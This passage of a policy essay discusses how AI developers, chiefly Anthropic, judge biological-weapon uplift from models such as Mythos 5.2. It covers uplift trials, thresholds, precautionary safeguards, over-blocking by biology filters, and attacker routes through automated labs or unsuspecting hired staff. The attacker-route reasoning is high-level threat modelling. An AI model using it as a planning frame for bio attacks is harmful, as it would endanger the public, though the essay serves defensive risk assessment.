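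*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives some of the evidence for the November decision. Thirty-two participants each used the model on a task about either rare earths or viruses that infect bacteria, and 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was often wrong about which ideas were new and which details mattered.

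The low feasibility scores are stronger evidence for Anthropic's decision than the time estimates are against it. Nobody did the tasks without the model, so the 15-day figure is an opinion rather than a measured baseline, and an unworkable plan is of limited use to an attacker even if it is produced quickly. But the teams reported serious practical problems that may have come from the software around the model. A patient attacker could fix such problems, so the scores may understate what the model can do.

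Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably didn't cross the line, but asks what higher number would have. The question matters because, without a number named in advance, capabilities could rise gradually without any single increase being judged to cross the threshold. The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated one for novel weapons, so the June and November decisions may have used slightly different thresholds.

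MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that most of Anthropic's case for the previous version depended on exercises in which people tried and failed to get expert-level ideas and judgement out of the model. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May. Such exercises are slow and their results depend on who takes part, so they are a weak basis for a decision Anthropic now has to make every couple of months.

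### Acting when uplift can't be ruled out

Anthropic has sometimes added protections without concluding that a model had reached a capability threshold. It applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it couldn't rule out uplift (Anthropic, *System card*, 2025). *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that a year later, Anthropic introduced protections against novel weapons with Mythos 5, even though it had judged the model to be below the CB-2 threshold.

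One objection to restricting a model whenever its developer can't rule out harm is that weak evidence can then decide the matter. Peppin and colleagues argued that showing whether AI increases biological risk requires both a sound theory of how it would do so and a robust test of that theory. A company following this rule needs neither. A trial with ten people in each group can almost never rule out a doubling, so under this rule a worse trial strengthens the case for restrictions.

 

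But this objection applies equally to the opposite rule. If a company acted only on proof of uplift, the same bad trial would justify releasing the model without protections. The evidence is equally weak under either rule, so the decision has to depend on how much harm each mistake would do.

In Righetti's risk model, AI coaching leads to an extra 12,000 deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion. If there were a 5% chance that a new AI model provided that much help, the expected harm would be roughly $5 billion a year, and safeguards that prevented it would be worth buying at almost any realistic price. If Righetti's figure were 100 times too high, the expected harm would be $50 million a year, and whether the safeguards were worth buying would depend on their cost. When the evidence is poor, cheap safeguards are therefore much easier to justify than expensive ones.

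Filters on biology questions can also block useful research, because dangerous and useful research overlap. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Suppose a filter screens a million biology questions, ten of them from attackers. If it stops nine of those ten and wrongly stops 1% of the rest, it blocks about 10,000 harmless questions along with the nine dangerous ones.

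Anthropic evidently decided that its filter was stopping too much. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The company has also tried to reduce unnecessary blocking by offering different users different levels of access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has the strong safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity research can apply for Mythos.

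The August change shows that a developer can undo a precaution that turns out to be too strict. It can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, so weak evidence of danger should count for more when it decides whether to release one. A precaution is also easier to accept if the developer says beforehand what evidence would end it. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels below the main thresholds, based on how far a model reduces bottlenecks. These levels would suit a danger that grows gradually, but only if each has a measurable definition, so that developers can tell when a model has crossed it.

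### Learners, machines and hired help

Most of this work assumes that the attacker learns from the AI. Righetti calls the AI a "coach", and the main inputs to that analysis are the shares of people who could do the laboratory work themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's influenza question likewise assumes that AI enables non-experts to make the virus.

Automation would change Righetti's results considerably. If an automated laboratory gave everyone in the model the 20% success rate that biologists with doctorates have now, and the other inputs stayed the same, the annual risk would be about 2.8%. Three-quarters of that risk would come from the least skilled group rather than the most skilled. The real figure would depend on whether the laboratory checked its customers, and the model has no separate input for that. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that automated laboratories are already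 reducing the need for years of hands-on training.

The cyber models handle automation better, because they can represent an agent that works around the clock as more attempts per attacker. They also include purchased skill implicitly, since criminals buy tools and services and a baseline built from real incidents reflects what they can buy. But the four factors don't separate out how much of an attacker's success comes from buying, so it is hard to predict what would happen if AI replaced the sellers.

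Among the thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum lists, OpenAI's "Critical" level is the clearest about automation. One way a model can reach this level is by completing the whole process of making a biological threat "without human intervention" when connected to equipment. An attacker could also use AI in ways that fall between coaching a novice and fully automating a laboratory, such as having it design the work and paying unsuspecting staff to do it. None of the listed thresholds mentions hired help.

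An attacker can choose whichever route is most likely to work. If a novice had a 2% chance of learning a step, a 10% chance of automating it and a 5% chance of hiring someone to do it, a risk model that included only learning would put the chance of success at 2%, although an attacker who chose the best route would have at least a 10% chance. Forecasters and developers could avoid this error by estimating the chance of success by each route for each bottleneck, taking into account the chance that a supplier or contractor reports the attacker.
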